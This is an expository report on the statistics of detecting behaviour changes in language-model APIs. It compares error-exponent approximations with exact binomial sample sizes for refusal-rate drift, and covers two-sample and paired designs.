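# How many samples it takes to detect that a language model's behaviour has changed

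## What is compared, and what counts as an error

Deciding from its outputs alone whether a language model has changed is a problem in hypothesis testing, the part of statistics that deals with choosing between two explanations of the same data. A model's output is usually partly random, so an unchanged model may well give two different answers to the same question. One different answer is therefore weak evidence of a change, and the tester has to compare many answers from before the suspected change with many from after it. The number needed depends on a few quantities, most of which the tester can write down in advance.

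The question comes up because most users reach these models through an API, which takes in text and returns text, and never see the weights, the numbers set by training. A provider can retrain the model, fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples), quantize it (store its weights at lower precision to save money) or rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation). In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) add infrastructure causes such as software versions, the choice of chip and requests sent to a misconfigured server. They cite three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached Grok on X, and bugs at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

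Some changes affect only some users. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) records how strongly xAI's Grok 4 endorsed a piece of pseudo-science in October 2025. On the web interface, the scores ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33; two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75. Through the API, the mean was 24.8 both times. The paper attributes the jump to an unannounced configuration change, which is plausible, but xAI did not officially explain it. Behaviour can also change through the API, where *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports large changes in ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 between mid-August and early October.

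### Two distributions

With fixed weights, prompts and sampling settings, a model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) argues for comparing these whole distributions, since a subtle shift may not show in any single answer. Here, P is the output distribution of the reference model, which is the baseline, and Q is that of the model under test. This report calls the model under test the "changed model", though it may not have changed. Drift means any difference between P and Q on the prompts of interest. When there are several prompts, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, pick a prompt at random from a list, sample a response to it, and treat the pair as one draw.

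Drift in this sense is measured for a whole set-up, not for the weights alone. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats the weights, the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) and the reasoning mode as one package, because the same weights can answer very differently with reasoning switched on and off. Similarly, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a new scoring rule or a new way of eliciting answers changes the measured harm rate even if the model hasn't changed.

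A tester who wants to attribute a difference to the provider must keep everything else the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) does this by sending byte-identical prompts to one dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 on two occasions. It still describes any difference only as a change in the responses returned under that model identifier, because an outsider cannot see what caused it.

Often the tester looks at a single feature of each response, such as whether it is a refusal. Suppose the reference model refuses 5% of a set of borderline requests and the changed model refuses 10%. P and Q then reduce to these two numbers, which makes the mathematics easy. But a model that gives worse advice and refuses as often as before has not drifted by this measure.

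### False alarms, misses and the best test

The false alarm rate, alpha, is the probability that a test reports drift when P and Q are the same. The miss rate, beta, is the probability that it fails to report drift when Q differs from P. Statisticians also call these the type I and type II error rates. Power is one minus beta. Alpha is conventionally set at 5% and power at 80%, but evaluators can choose other values. Kaplan notes that a miss can mean that an unsafe model passes. An evaluator who considers a miss worse than a false alarm would choose a higher power.

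If the tester knows both P and Q, the test that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson described in 1933 has the lowest miss rate for a given bound on false alarms (Suresh, 2020, *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance*). For each output x, the tester computes the log-likelihood ratio, ln(P(x)/Q(x)), which is positive if x is more likely under P and negative if x is more likely under Q. The tester then adds up these values over independent outputs and reports drift if the total falls below a threshold, which is set so that alpha stays within its limit.

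In the refusal example, each refusal adds ln(0.05/0.10) = −0.693 to the total and each ordinary answer adds ln(0.95/0.90) = +0.054, so it takes about 13 ordinary answers to offset one refusal. For 100 responses, the total depends only on the number of refusals, so the Neyman-Pearson test amounts to counting them. A tester who reports drift at ten or more refusals has a false alarm rate of 2.8% and a power of 55%. Lowering the threshold to nine raises the power to 68%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 6.3%, which is above the usual limit. With 100 responses, even the best available test can therefore miss a doubling of the refusal rate nearly half the time.

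### Three distances

How hard it is to tell P from Q depends on how far apart they are. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, review ten ways of measuring this distance, three of which recur in the theory of testing.

Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. When the possible outputs can be listed, it equals ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. A test reports drift when the outcome falls in a particular set, and that set is an event, so power minus alpha is at most the total variation. Equivalently, alpha plus beta is at least one minus the total variation.

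Relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average log-likelihood ratio when the outputs come from P: D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The order of P and Q matters. In the refusal example, D(P||Q) is 0.0167 and D(Q||P) is 0.0207.

Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities. In the version that runs from 0 to 1, its square is h² = 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x)). Conventions differ, which makes mistakes easy. Gibbs and Su use an unsquared distance that runs from 0 to √2, which is 0.096 for the refusal example. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, use h², which is 0.0046 for the same example.

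The table gives the three for a single response, with a second pair of refusal rates for comparison.

| Distance | 5% against 10% | 45% against 50% | Over n independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.050 | 0.050 | no simple rule |
| Relative entropy, P to Q (nats) | 0.0167 | 0.0050 | n times the single value |
| Squared Hellinger distance, h² | 0.0046 | 0.0013 | 1 − (1 − h²)ⁿ |

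Both pairs differ by five percentage points, so their total variation is the same, but the relative entropy is more than three times as large for the low rates. Counts of rare events fluctuate less, which makes a five-point increase easier to detect from 5% than from 45%. The total variation for one response therefore isn't enough to determine the sample size. The other two measures are more useful because their values for many responses are simple to calculate from their values for one. Over 100 responses in the 5% case, the relative entropy is 1.67 nats and h² is 0.37. The total variation, which has to be calculated from the binomial distribution, is 0.67. A tester who reports drift at eight or more refusals gets the smallest possible sum of the two error rates, but still has 12.8% false alarms and 20.6% misses.

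### What counts as one sample

These calculations assume independent samples, but what counts as one sample differs between studies of language models. Chauvin and colleagues use a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. They send a prompt repeatedly and analyse only the first token of each reply. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) treats one list of these as a sample. Gao and colleagues use whole responses. Kaplan uses questions, so one of his sets, which has 30 questions in six wordings each, contains 180 prompts but only 30 independent units.

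Whether repeated answers to one question count as separate samples depends on the claim. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) grants that repeats in fresh conversations, with the same prompt and settings, may be independent draws from the model's output distribution. Each repeat counts separately if the claim is only that the model has changed on a particular set of 25 prompts. But if the claim is that the model now refuses borderline requests more often in general, the prompts are themselves a sample from a larger population, and a thousand answers to one prompt still provide a sample of only one prompt.

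*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how the variance of the average score depends on the number of questions, n, and the number of answers to each, K. The variance is (V + W/K)/n, where V is the variance between questions in their true average score and W is the average variance of repeated answers to the same question. More answers per question shrink only the W term. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong scoring and all levels of difficulty equally common, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two answers per question then cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number cuts it by more than two thirds. Repeating 100 questions therefore never gives a more precise average than asking 300 questions once.

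Survey statisticians measure the information lost to correlated answers as a design effect. If each question has m answers, and answers to the same question have correlation ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, or about 25 per prompt. The correlation was only 0.171, but the design effect was 5.15, which reduced the effective sample size to about 1,716. The paper's confidence intervals were therefore too narrow by a factor of about 2.3 (the square root of 5.15), though its main effects kept their direction when the analysis accounted for clustering.

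The size of the correction varies widely. Miller found that allowing for shared passages multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. This makes the test equivalent to about 1,030 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10. In one measurement from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), treating every row as independent would inflate the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

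Evaluators often have a second model grade the responses, and a grader that misjudges an item once tends to misjudge it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on the VerifyBench benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

Most of these figures concern average scores. In a test for drift, both models can answer the same questions. A question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes part of the effect of difficulty. The relevant correlation is then between these differences, and it may be smaller.

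### What fixes the number of samples

The required sample size depends on how large the drift is, which error rates the tester will accept, whether the tester knows P or has to sample it, and whether the tester knows in advance what form the drift takes.

The number of samples needed usually depends most on the size of the drift. For small drifts, relative entropy and h² are roughly proportional to the square of the drift, so detecting a drift half as large takes about four times as many samples. Evaluators often do the reverse calculation and report a minimum detectable drift, the smallest drift that a given design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, Kaplan puts this minimum at 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the margin needed for 80% of results to pass it.

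Stricter error rates require only moderately larger samples. Kaplan's figures imply that raising power from 80% to 90% increases the minimum detectable drift by a factor of 1.16 if the number of questions stays the same. Detecting the original drift at 90% power takes about a third more questions.

In a one-sample test, the tester knows the reference distribution P exactly, so only the changed model's outputs add noise. In a two-sample test, the tester must also estimate P from reference outputs. If both models supply equal numbers of outputs and the drift is small, the variance of the difference roughly doubles. Each model then has to supply about twice as many outputs as the one-sample test needs, which makes the total about four times as large. Gao and colleagues allow the reference outputs to come from a developer's published weights or from the same API at an earlier date. Only published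 weights let the tester keep sampling from P, because the earlier version of the API is no longer available.

The Neyman-Pearson test needs Q, which specifies the form of the drift, and an auditor rarely has it. An auditor who expects more refusals can count them, but one who suspects only that something has changed must choose which features of the text to compare. Gao and colleagues point out that comparing accuracy misses every change that leaves accuracy the same, while a test that will eventually detect any difference may have little power in small samples. Testing is harder still when "no change" covers many acceptable distributions (a composite null), or when the tester checks the result after every new sample, which increases the chance of a false alarm.

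When P and Q are known, the theory gives the exact exponential rates, called error exponents, at which the error probabilities fall as the number of samples goes to infinity. Evaluators work far from that limit. Gao and colleagues' smallest design uses 250 responses from each model, Kaplan's has 30 independent questions, and HumanEval, a widely used coding test, has 164 problems. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against even the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred datapoints.

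Pensia and colleagues point out that asymptotic results guarantee nothing for any finite sample, and the error rates they predict can be far from the true ones. Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, give an example with 50 samples and a very strict limit on false alarms. The exponent alone predicts a miss rate of about one in a million, but the best possible test misses about one time in ten. An evaluator with tens to thousands of outputs needs to know when the exponent gives a usable sample size and when the finite-sample correction, which the exponent leaves out, matters more.

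## Two known distributions: error exponents against exact sample sizes

When the tester knows both P and Q, the Neyman-Pearson test is the best one available, and the tester only has to choose the number of responses. A developer is nearly in this position after measuring the reference model's refusal rate on a very large number of responses and deciding which higher rate would count as a problem. Suppose, as in the earlier refusal example, that the rate rises from 5% to 10% and the tester wants at most 5% false alarms and at least 80% power. Although error exponents describe exactly this test, at these error rates one standard exponent gives little more than half the right sample size, and another gives almost three times the right size.

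### Stein's lemma: the false alarm rate stays fixed

Let t be the test's threshold for the total log-likelihood ratio of n responses. A miss happens when the responses come from Q but the total exceeds t. Any n responses whose total exceeds t are at least e^t times as likely under P as under Q, so the miss rate is at most e^(−t). The tester therefore wants t as high as the false alarm limit allows.

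Write D for D(P||Q). When the outputs come from P, the total has a mean of nD, and its average per response settles at D as n grows. For any fixed false alarm rate, t can then be nD minus something that grows more slowly than n. This gives Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein:

ln β = −nD + o(n)

Here o(n) is a remainder that becomes negligible relative to n as n grows. Dropping it gives a sample size of n = ln(1/β)/D. In the refusal example, D is 0.0167 and ln(1/0.2) is 1.61, so the estimate is about 96 responses.

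The false alarm rate doesn't appear in this formula, so Stein's estimate is the same whether the tester tolerates one false alarm in three or one in a thousand. This suggests that the remainder matters. With 96 responses, a tester who reports drift at nine or more refusals has a false alarm rate of 5.1% and a power of 63%, well short of 80%.

### Hoeffding and Chernoff: both errors fall

Wassily Hoeffding studied tests in which both error rates shrink exponentially. If the false alarm rate must be at most e^(−na), the best possible miss rate falls roughly as e^(−nb), where b is the smallest value of D(R||Q) among all distributions R with D(R||P) at most a. The best R lies between P and Q and is proportional to P(x)^s Q(x)^(1−s) for some s between 0 and 1. A larger a moves the best R closer to Q, which makes b smaller. *Hypothesis Testing and Information Theory* (Blahut, 1974) describes this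 trade-off with an error-exponent function, developed by analogy with the theory of communication over noisy channels.

For refusals, R is a rate r between 5% and 10%, and the test reports drift when the observed rate exceeds r. At r = 7.24%, both exponents equal 0.00465 per response. This value is the Chernoff information, C. If both error rates must be at most 5%, the exponent alone gives n = ln(20)/C, or about 644 responses. For 5% false alarms and 20% misses, the best threshold is r = 7.63%, and the exponents give about 476 responses.

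These numbers are larger than necessary but safe, because the exponential expressions are upper bounds on the error rates at every sample size. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (Kazemi, Pensia and Jog, 2025) gives the underlying inequality for a weighted average of the two errors. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* gives the unweighted form, in which the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is at most e^(−nC). With 100 responses, that bound is 63%, nearly twice the true minimum of 33.4%.

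### The Hellinger rule and unequal errors

If both error rates must be at most δ, the required sample size is of order ln(1/δ)/h², where h² is the squared Hellinger distance. "Of order" means that the true number is within constant factors of this expression for all P and Q that are not very far apart. The rule works because h² is close to C when P and Q are close. In the refusal example, h² is 0.0046 and C is 0.00465. Pensia and colleagues count this as a success for the asymptotic theory, since the formula suggested by an infinite sample gives the right scale for a finite one.

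A constant factor can still be the difference between an afternoon's evaluation and a week's. Kazemi and colleagues narrow it down to a factor of four between explicit upper and lower bounds. If drift and no drift are equally likely beforehand and the average error must be at most δ, their result puts n between one quarter and one times

ln(1/(2δ)) / −ln(1 − h²)

For refusals and an average error of 1%, the formula gives between 211 and 844 responses, and the normal approximation gives about 580. In this equal-odds case, the formula requires an average error of at most 1/32, so it doesn't cover the conventional error rates of 5% and 20%.

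The Hellinger rule becomes unreliable when one error limit is far stricter than the other. Pensia and colleagues show this with a behaviour that one distribution never produces. Suppose the reference model never gives a certain kind of answer and the changed model gives it 1% of the time. The tester reports drift as soon as one such answer appears. This test never raises a false alarm, so a stricter false alarm limit requires no more responses. It takes 161 responses to bring the miss rate below 20% and 1,375 to bring it down to one in a million.

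If the behaviour disappears instead, the tester reports drift when no such answer appears, and the false alarm rate is now the one that takes 1,375 responses to bring down to one in a million. h² and C don't reflect this difference because they are the same in both directions. Pensia and colleagues found that a sample size based on h² alone can be too large by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the stricter limit. Their formula is correct up to constants for any pair of limits up to 1/8, and it agrees with the Hellinger rule as long as the smaller limit isn't much below the square of the larger one.

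### Strassen's correction

Volker Strassen worked out what Stein's lemma leaves out. Let σ² be the variance of one log-likelihood ratio when the outputs come from P, and let z_α be the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α (1.645 for 5%). Then

ln β = −nD + z_α σ√n − ½ ln n + O(1)

where O(1) stands for a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The square-root term is the price of controlling false alarms. Under P, the total varies around nD with a standard deviation of σ√n, so the threshold has to lie z_α of these below the mean. The logarithmic term works in the tester's favour. The bound e^(−t) treats every missed total as if it lay exactly on the threshold, and most lie above it, where outputs from Q are rarer still.

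With the O(1) term dropped, the formula gives 137 responses for the refusal example, which is much better than Stein's 96, but partly by luck. Dropping the logarithmic term as well raises the estimate to 428. For a rise from 5% to 5.5%, the formula without its O(1) term gives 39 responses, while the normal approximation gives about 12,100. The O(1) term contains −ln σ, which becomes large when the drift is small, so a tester can't safely ignore it.

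Lungu and Kontoyiannis compare these approximations in what they call an expository note. In their 50-sample example, P produces a 1 with probability 0.6 and Q with probability 0.25. This drift is so large that 15 observations would be enough to detect it at the conventional error rates. They set much stricter limits on false alarms, and the table gives the best test's true miss rate beside four approximations.

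| False alarm limit | True miss rate | Stein | Strassen | Hoeffding | Refined expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00006 | 0.098 | 0.000001 | 84.2 | 0.804 | 0.083 |
| 0.00018 | 0.055 | 0.000001 | 18.8 | 0.639 | 0.056 |
| 0.00052 | 0.029 | 0.000001 | 4.23 | 0.472 | 0.035 |
| 0.00762 | 0.003 | 0.000001 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 0.005 |
| 0.01604 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.011 | 0.071 | 0.002 |

Stein's estimate is the same in every row because it ignores the false alarm limit. Strassen's formula gives probabilities far above 1 in the rows with strict limits, where the square-root term outweighs the leading one. The note's table misplaces the decimal point in two other Strassen entries, printing 0.096 and 0.022 where the formula gives 0.96 and 0.22. Hoeffding's exponent gives a valid upper bound, but it is too high by a factor of eight in the first row and about seventy in the last.

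The refined expansion keeps Hoeffding's exponent and subtracts ln(n)/(2(1 − s)), where s is the weight on P in the compromise distribution R. It is within about 20% of the exact value in the three strictest rows and off by a factor of about two in the loosest row. It therefore works when the false alarm limit is very strict for the number of samples available.

The usual 5% limit is not strict in this sense. In the refusal example, the expansion is undefined below 146 responses, because a 5% limit then corresponds to a larger exponent than any compromise between P and Q can give. At 169 responses, the expansion predicts a miss rate of 6%, but the best test misses about 18% of the time.

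### Small drifts

Evaluators usually care about drifts that are small, at ordinary error rates, and there a simpler approximation works. Suppose Q(x) = P(x)(1 + εg(x)), where ε is small and g has an average of zero under P. Expanding the logarithm gives

ln(P(x)/Q(x)) ≈ −εg(x) + ½ε²g(x)²

Under P, the first term averages to zero and the second to ½ε²E[g²], so D ≈ ½ε²E[g²]. Almost all the variance comes from the first term, and it equals ε²E[g²], or 2D. Under Q, the same calculation gives a mean of −D and the same variance. By the central limit theorem, the total over n responses is nearly normal. Its mean is nD under P and −nD under Q, and its standard deviation is √(2nD) under both.

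The threshold must lie z_α standard deviations below nD to control false alarms, and z_β standard deviations above −nD to control misses. Both are possible once the distance between the means, 2nD, equals (z_α + z_β)√(2nD). Solving for n gives

n = (z_α + z_β)² / (2D)

With a one-sided 5% limit on false alarms and 80% power, z_α + z_β is 1.645 + 0.842, so the Gaussian formula gives n = 3.1/D, while Stein's formula gives 1.6/D. If the miss rate must also be 5%, the Gaussian formula gives 5.4/D and Stein's gives 3.0/D. The Chernoff exponent, which is about D/4 for small drifts, gives 12/D for both errors at 5%. Stein's formula therefore gives a little over half the number of samples needed, and the Chernoff exponent gives more than twice the number needed.

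Strassen's terms show why Stein's estimate is wrong. At n = 3.1/D, the leading term −nD, which is the only one Stein's lemma keeps, is −3.09. The square-root term, which corrects for false alarms, is larger in magnitude, at +4.09. The remaining terms contribute −2.61, which offsets only part of that correction and brings the sum to −1.61, the logarithm of 20%.

The Chernoff exponent has the opposite problem. It accounts for the position of the threshold but replaces the normal tail probability with its exponential factor, e^(−z²/2). At 1.645 standard deviations, that factor is 0.26, while the true tail probability is 0.05. To bring the factor down to 0.05, the threshold has to be 2.45 standard deviations from each mean, which multiplies the sample size by (2.45/1.645)², or about 2.2.

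Both gaps remain even for very small drifts, although detecting these takes very large samples and the theorems concern large samples. In the theorems, P and Q stay fixed while n grows, so nD goes to infinity and the error rates go to zero. A tester who instead fixes the error rates and looks for smaller and smaller drifts increases n only in proportion to 1/D. For the conventional rates, nD stays at 3.1, so all the terms in Strassen's formula that depend on it keep their relative sizes.

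The same pattern holds for refusal rates. If the rate rises from 5% to either 10%, 7.5% or 5.5%, Stein's formula gives 96, 318 and about 6,500 responses respectively, and the normal approximation gives 149, 539 and about 12,100. The normal approximation is therefore larger by a factor of 1.55, 1.69 and 1.86, and this factor approaches 1.92 as the drift shrinks.

### From 5% to 10%, exactly

A doubling of the refusal rate isn't quite a small drift. The log-likelihood ratio has a variance of 0.027 under P and 0.050 under Q, when the small-drift argument would have both equal to 2D, or 0.033. Putting D into the small-drift formula gives 185 responses. The usual normal approximation for proportions uses the two binomial variances separately:

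n = ((1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / 0.05)² ≈ 149

The binomial distribution gives the exact error rates. Because the number of refusals is a whole number, the tester can't set the false alarm rate to exactly 5%, which none of the formulas take into account. With 149 responses, reporting drift at 13 or more refusals gives a false alarm rate of 3.7% and power of 74%. Lowering the threshold to 12 raises the power to 82% and the false alarm rate to 7.1%.

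The smallest sample that meets both requirements is 169, with a threshold of 14 refusals. The false alarm rate is then 4.5% and the power is 80.6%. A slightly larger sample can fail. With 172 responses, a threshold of 14 gives 5.1% false alarms, and a threshold of 15 doesn't reach 80% power until 180 responses. Every sample size has a suitable threshold only from 191 onwards. A tester who wants a false alarm rate of exactly 5% can report drift with some fixed probability when the count is on the boundary, which reduces the required sample to 164.

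The normal approximation is therefore about 10% too low, partly because counts of rare events are skewed. *Third-order Analysis of Channel Coding in the Small-to-Moderate Deviations Regime* (2022) derives the corresponding skewness-like term for hypothesis tests whose error rates lie between fixed and exponentially small. A better expansion is unnecessary for a count of refusals, because a computer can quickly add up the binomial probabilities.

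A larger sample doesn't protect against a wrong assumption about P or Q. If the changed model refuses 8% of requests instead of the assumed 10%, the design with 169 responses detects the change only 49% of the time. If the changed model refuses less often than before, the test almost never reports drift, because it is designed to detect only an increase. An error in P is worse because it affects the false alarm rate. If the reference model actually refuses 6% of requests but the tester assumed 5%, the false alarm rate is 14%, and collecting more responses raises it further. When the tester must also estimate P from samples, the design must allow for the uncertainty in that estimate.

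### What a guarantee costs

*Finite Blocklength Regime* (Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú, 2010) puts explicit bounds on the error in Strassen's formula, so the approximation comes with a guarantee. The proof uses the Berry-Esseen theorem, which limits how far the distribution of a standardised sum can be from the normal distribution. In the version that Lungu and Kontoyiannis use, the two distribution functions differ by at most B/√n at any point, where B is half the third absolute central moment of one log-likelihood ratio, divided by σ³.

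To be certain of keeping the false-alarm rate below α, the tester then has to aim for a rate of α − B/√n, which is positive only when n is greater than (B/α)². For the refusal example, B is 2.08, so the upper bound on the miss rate exists only from 1,725 responses, although the test already has the required power at 169. At 1,725 responses, the bound guarantees a miss rate below 15%, while the true miss rate is less than one in ten million.

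The Berry-Esseen theorem has to cover the worst distribution with the same variance and third moment, and its bound is loose for a refusal count. At 149 responses, it allows the normal approximation to be wrong by 17 percentage points, but the actual error near the threshold of 13 refusals is less than two percentage points. Tan's monograph, *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015), gives a more general version, for variables that need not have the same distribution, with a constant of 6 in place of ½. Because of the larger constant, a tester who relied on that version would need about 248,000 responses before the guarantee applied.

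Better guarantees exist for the same test. Hoeffding's exponents give a valid one at 476 responses. Lungu and Kontoyiannis prove an upper bound with explicit constants for their refined expansion. The bound holds at every sample size for which the expansion is defined, and in the refusal example it guarantees 80% power from about 320 responses, the smallest guaranteed sample size of the three. Without the constants, the expansion is inaccurate at a 5% false alarm limit.

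| Method | Responses for 5% false alarms and 80% power | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stein's exponent | 96 | estimate |
| Strassen's formula without its constant | 137 | estimate |
| Normal approximation for proportions | 149 | estimate |
| Exact binomial, randomised threshold | 164 | exact |
| Exact binomial, whole-number threshold | 169 | exact |
| Small-drift formula | 185 | estimate |
| Lungu and Kontoyiannis, explicit bound | 320 | guarantee |
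| Hoeffding's exponents | 476 | guarantee |
| Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú, explicit bound | 1,725 | guarantee |

Guarantees can be harder to use for whole texts. *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection using Finite Sample Concentration Inequalities* (Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2025) considers a tester who can see the probability that each candidate model assigns to every token. Model A's log-perplexity on a text is the average negative log of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens. This should be close to the average entropy of A's predictions if A wrote the text, and close to the cross-entropy between the two models if model B wrote it. Radvand and colleagues prove that both error rates fall exponentially with the length of the text, even though each token depends on the ones before it.

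Their bound on the probability that A's average surprise differs from its expected value by t or more, over N tokens, is

2 exp(−Nt² / (c ln K)²)

for small t, where K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. They prove that the constant c exists and is the same for all models, but the theorem doesn't give its value. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a difference of 0.1 nats and an error limit of 5%, the bound calls for about 43,000 tokens if c is 1, and four times as many if c is 2. A proof of exponential decay therefore doesn't by itself tell the tester how much text to collect.

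### Where the exponent dominates

The exponent gives an accurate sample size when the error limits are extremely strict. The next table uses the small-drift approximation and gives each sample size as a multiple of 1/D. In the middle columns, the false alarm rate is fixed at 5% and only the miss rate changes. In the last two columns, both error rates equal the value in the leftmost column.

| Error rate | Stein, false alarms at 5% | Gaussian, false alarms at 5% | Chernoff, both errors equal | Gaussian, both errors equal |
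|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 12.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 20.5 | 55.3 | 45.2 |
| One in a trillion | 27.6 | 37.7 | 110.5 | 99.0 |

Convergence is slow, especially for Stein's formula. With a miss rate of one in a trillion, the tester needs 36% more responses than Stein's formula gives. The Chernoff exponent converges faster and is 12% too high at the same level. In the small-drift approximation, Stein's leading term is larger than the square-root correction only if the permitted miss rate is lower than the permitted false alarm rate. The usual choice is a 5% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, so the correction is always larger at those rates.

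Few one-off evaluations need error rates of one in a million. Such low rates make more sense for an automated system that runs a very large number of tests and must keep the total number of false alarms low. In continuous monitoring, relative entropy instead predicts the average delay before an alarm.

Even at ordinary error rates, D is useful for comparing designs. For small drifts at fixed error rates, the sample size is proportional to 1/D, so a tester can use D to choose between prompt sets without knowing the constant of proportionality. By D's estimate, detecting a rise in refusals from 45% to 50% takes 3.3 times as many responses as detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. The normal approximation gives 614 and 149 responses, a ratio of 4.1. A tester using D would therefore choose the better prompt set but underestimate the reduction in sample size.

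## A refusal rate or a rare behaviour, with both models sampled

A tester seldom knows the reference model's refusal rate exactly and usually has to compare a sample of answers from each model, so both measured rates are noisy. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% then takes about 435 responses from each model, compared with about 150 from the model under test when the reference rate is known. Detecting a change in a behaviour that appears in fewer than one response in a hundred can take thousands of responses, and the normal approximation behind these figures becomes unreliable at such low rates.

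### The two-sample formula

Let p be the reference model's refusal rate and q the changed model's, and suppose the tester samples n independent responses from each. The variance of the difference between the two observed rates is (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))/n. If nothing has changed, both models have the same rate, which the tester estimates by pooling the samples. For planning, the pooled rate is p̄ = (p + q)/2, which gives the difference a variance of 2p̄(1 − p̄)/n.

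The drift must equal 1.960 standard errors for the two-sided 5% threshold, calculated from the pooled rate, plus 0.842 standard errors for 80% power, calculated from the separate rates. Solving for n gives

n = (1.960 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² / (q − p)²

For 5% against 10%, the two terms in the bracket are 0.730 and 0.312, so n is (1.042/0.05)², or about 435 responses per model.

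The one-sample design needed about 149 responses to detect the same drift. Making the test two-sided, so that it also detects a fall in refusals, raises this to 185. Sampling the reference model as well roughly doubles the number, to 370 responses from each model. It rises further, to 435 from each, because the two-sample test sets its threshold from the pooled rate of 7.5%, and counts vary more at that rate than at 5%. In total the tester collects 870 responses, almost six times the original 149.

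Sampling both models means the tester no longer has to assume a baseline. The two-sample test estimates it from the data, so its false alarm rate stays near 5%. A wrong guess about the baseline during planning only reduces the test's power somewhat. With 435 responses from each model, the test detects a rise from 6% to 11% about 75% of the time.

These figures assume independent prompts and a single behaviour chosen in advance. Correlated questions, or many behaviours tested at once, require more.

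### A large stored reference sample

An organisation that expects to repeat the comparison can collect a large reference sample once and keep it. If the reference sample is k times as large as the new one, the number of new responses is

n = (1.960 √((1 + 1/k) p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(q(1 − q) + p(1 − p)/k))² / (q − p)²

where p̄ is now (q + kp)/(1 + k). With 1,000 stored responses, the tester needs about 250 new ones to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, which is 43% fewer than with equal samples. Doubling the stored sample to about 2,100 only reduces the number of new responses to 211, and an unlimited stored sample brings it down to 185.

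New responses can't fully make up for a small stored sample. Even a tester who knew the changed model's 10% rate exactly would need about 240 reference responses to reach 80% power. This matters most when a provider has replaced the reference model. A tester who saved only 100 responses before the update can't reach 80% power for this drift, however many they collect afterwards.

Reusing the stored sample also correlates the results of successive checks. If the sample contains too few refusals, every later check is more likely to report a rise. With 1,000 stored and 250 new responses, the results of two checks of an unchanged model have a correlation of 0.2. With stored and new samples of equal size, the correlation is 0.5, so a second alarm confirms the first less strongly than an independent check would.

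### The same prompts for both models

Sending the same prompts to both models removes part of the noise from differences between prompts. This can reduce the number of samples needed by more than using a large stored sample does.

Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes in 1947. Let b be the number of prompts that only the reference model refuses, c the number that only the changed model refuses, and n the total number of prompts. Prompts on which the models agree don't affect the difference between the two refusal rates, which is (c − b)/n. If the overall rate hasn't changed, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. McNemar's original version compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with 3.84, the 5% limit of a chi-square distribution. The exact version uses the binomial distribution for b + c coin tosses. For example, if b is 4 and c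 is 16, 20 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 1.2% of the time.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, used an exact one-sided paired test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make it less accurate. They compared variants of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 benchmark questions. One variant, which stored the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens at 8-bit precision, was 0.79 percentage points less accurate, with a p-value of 0.00002. A test that treated the two sets of answers as independent samples would have given a p-value of about 0.04.

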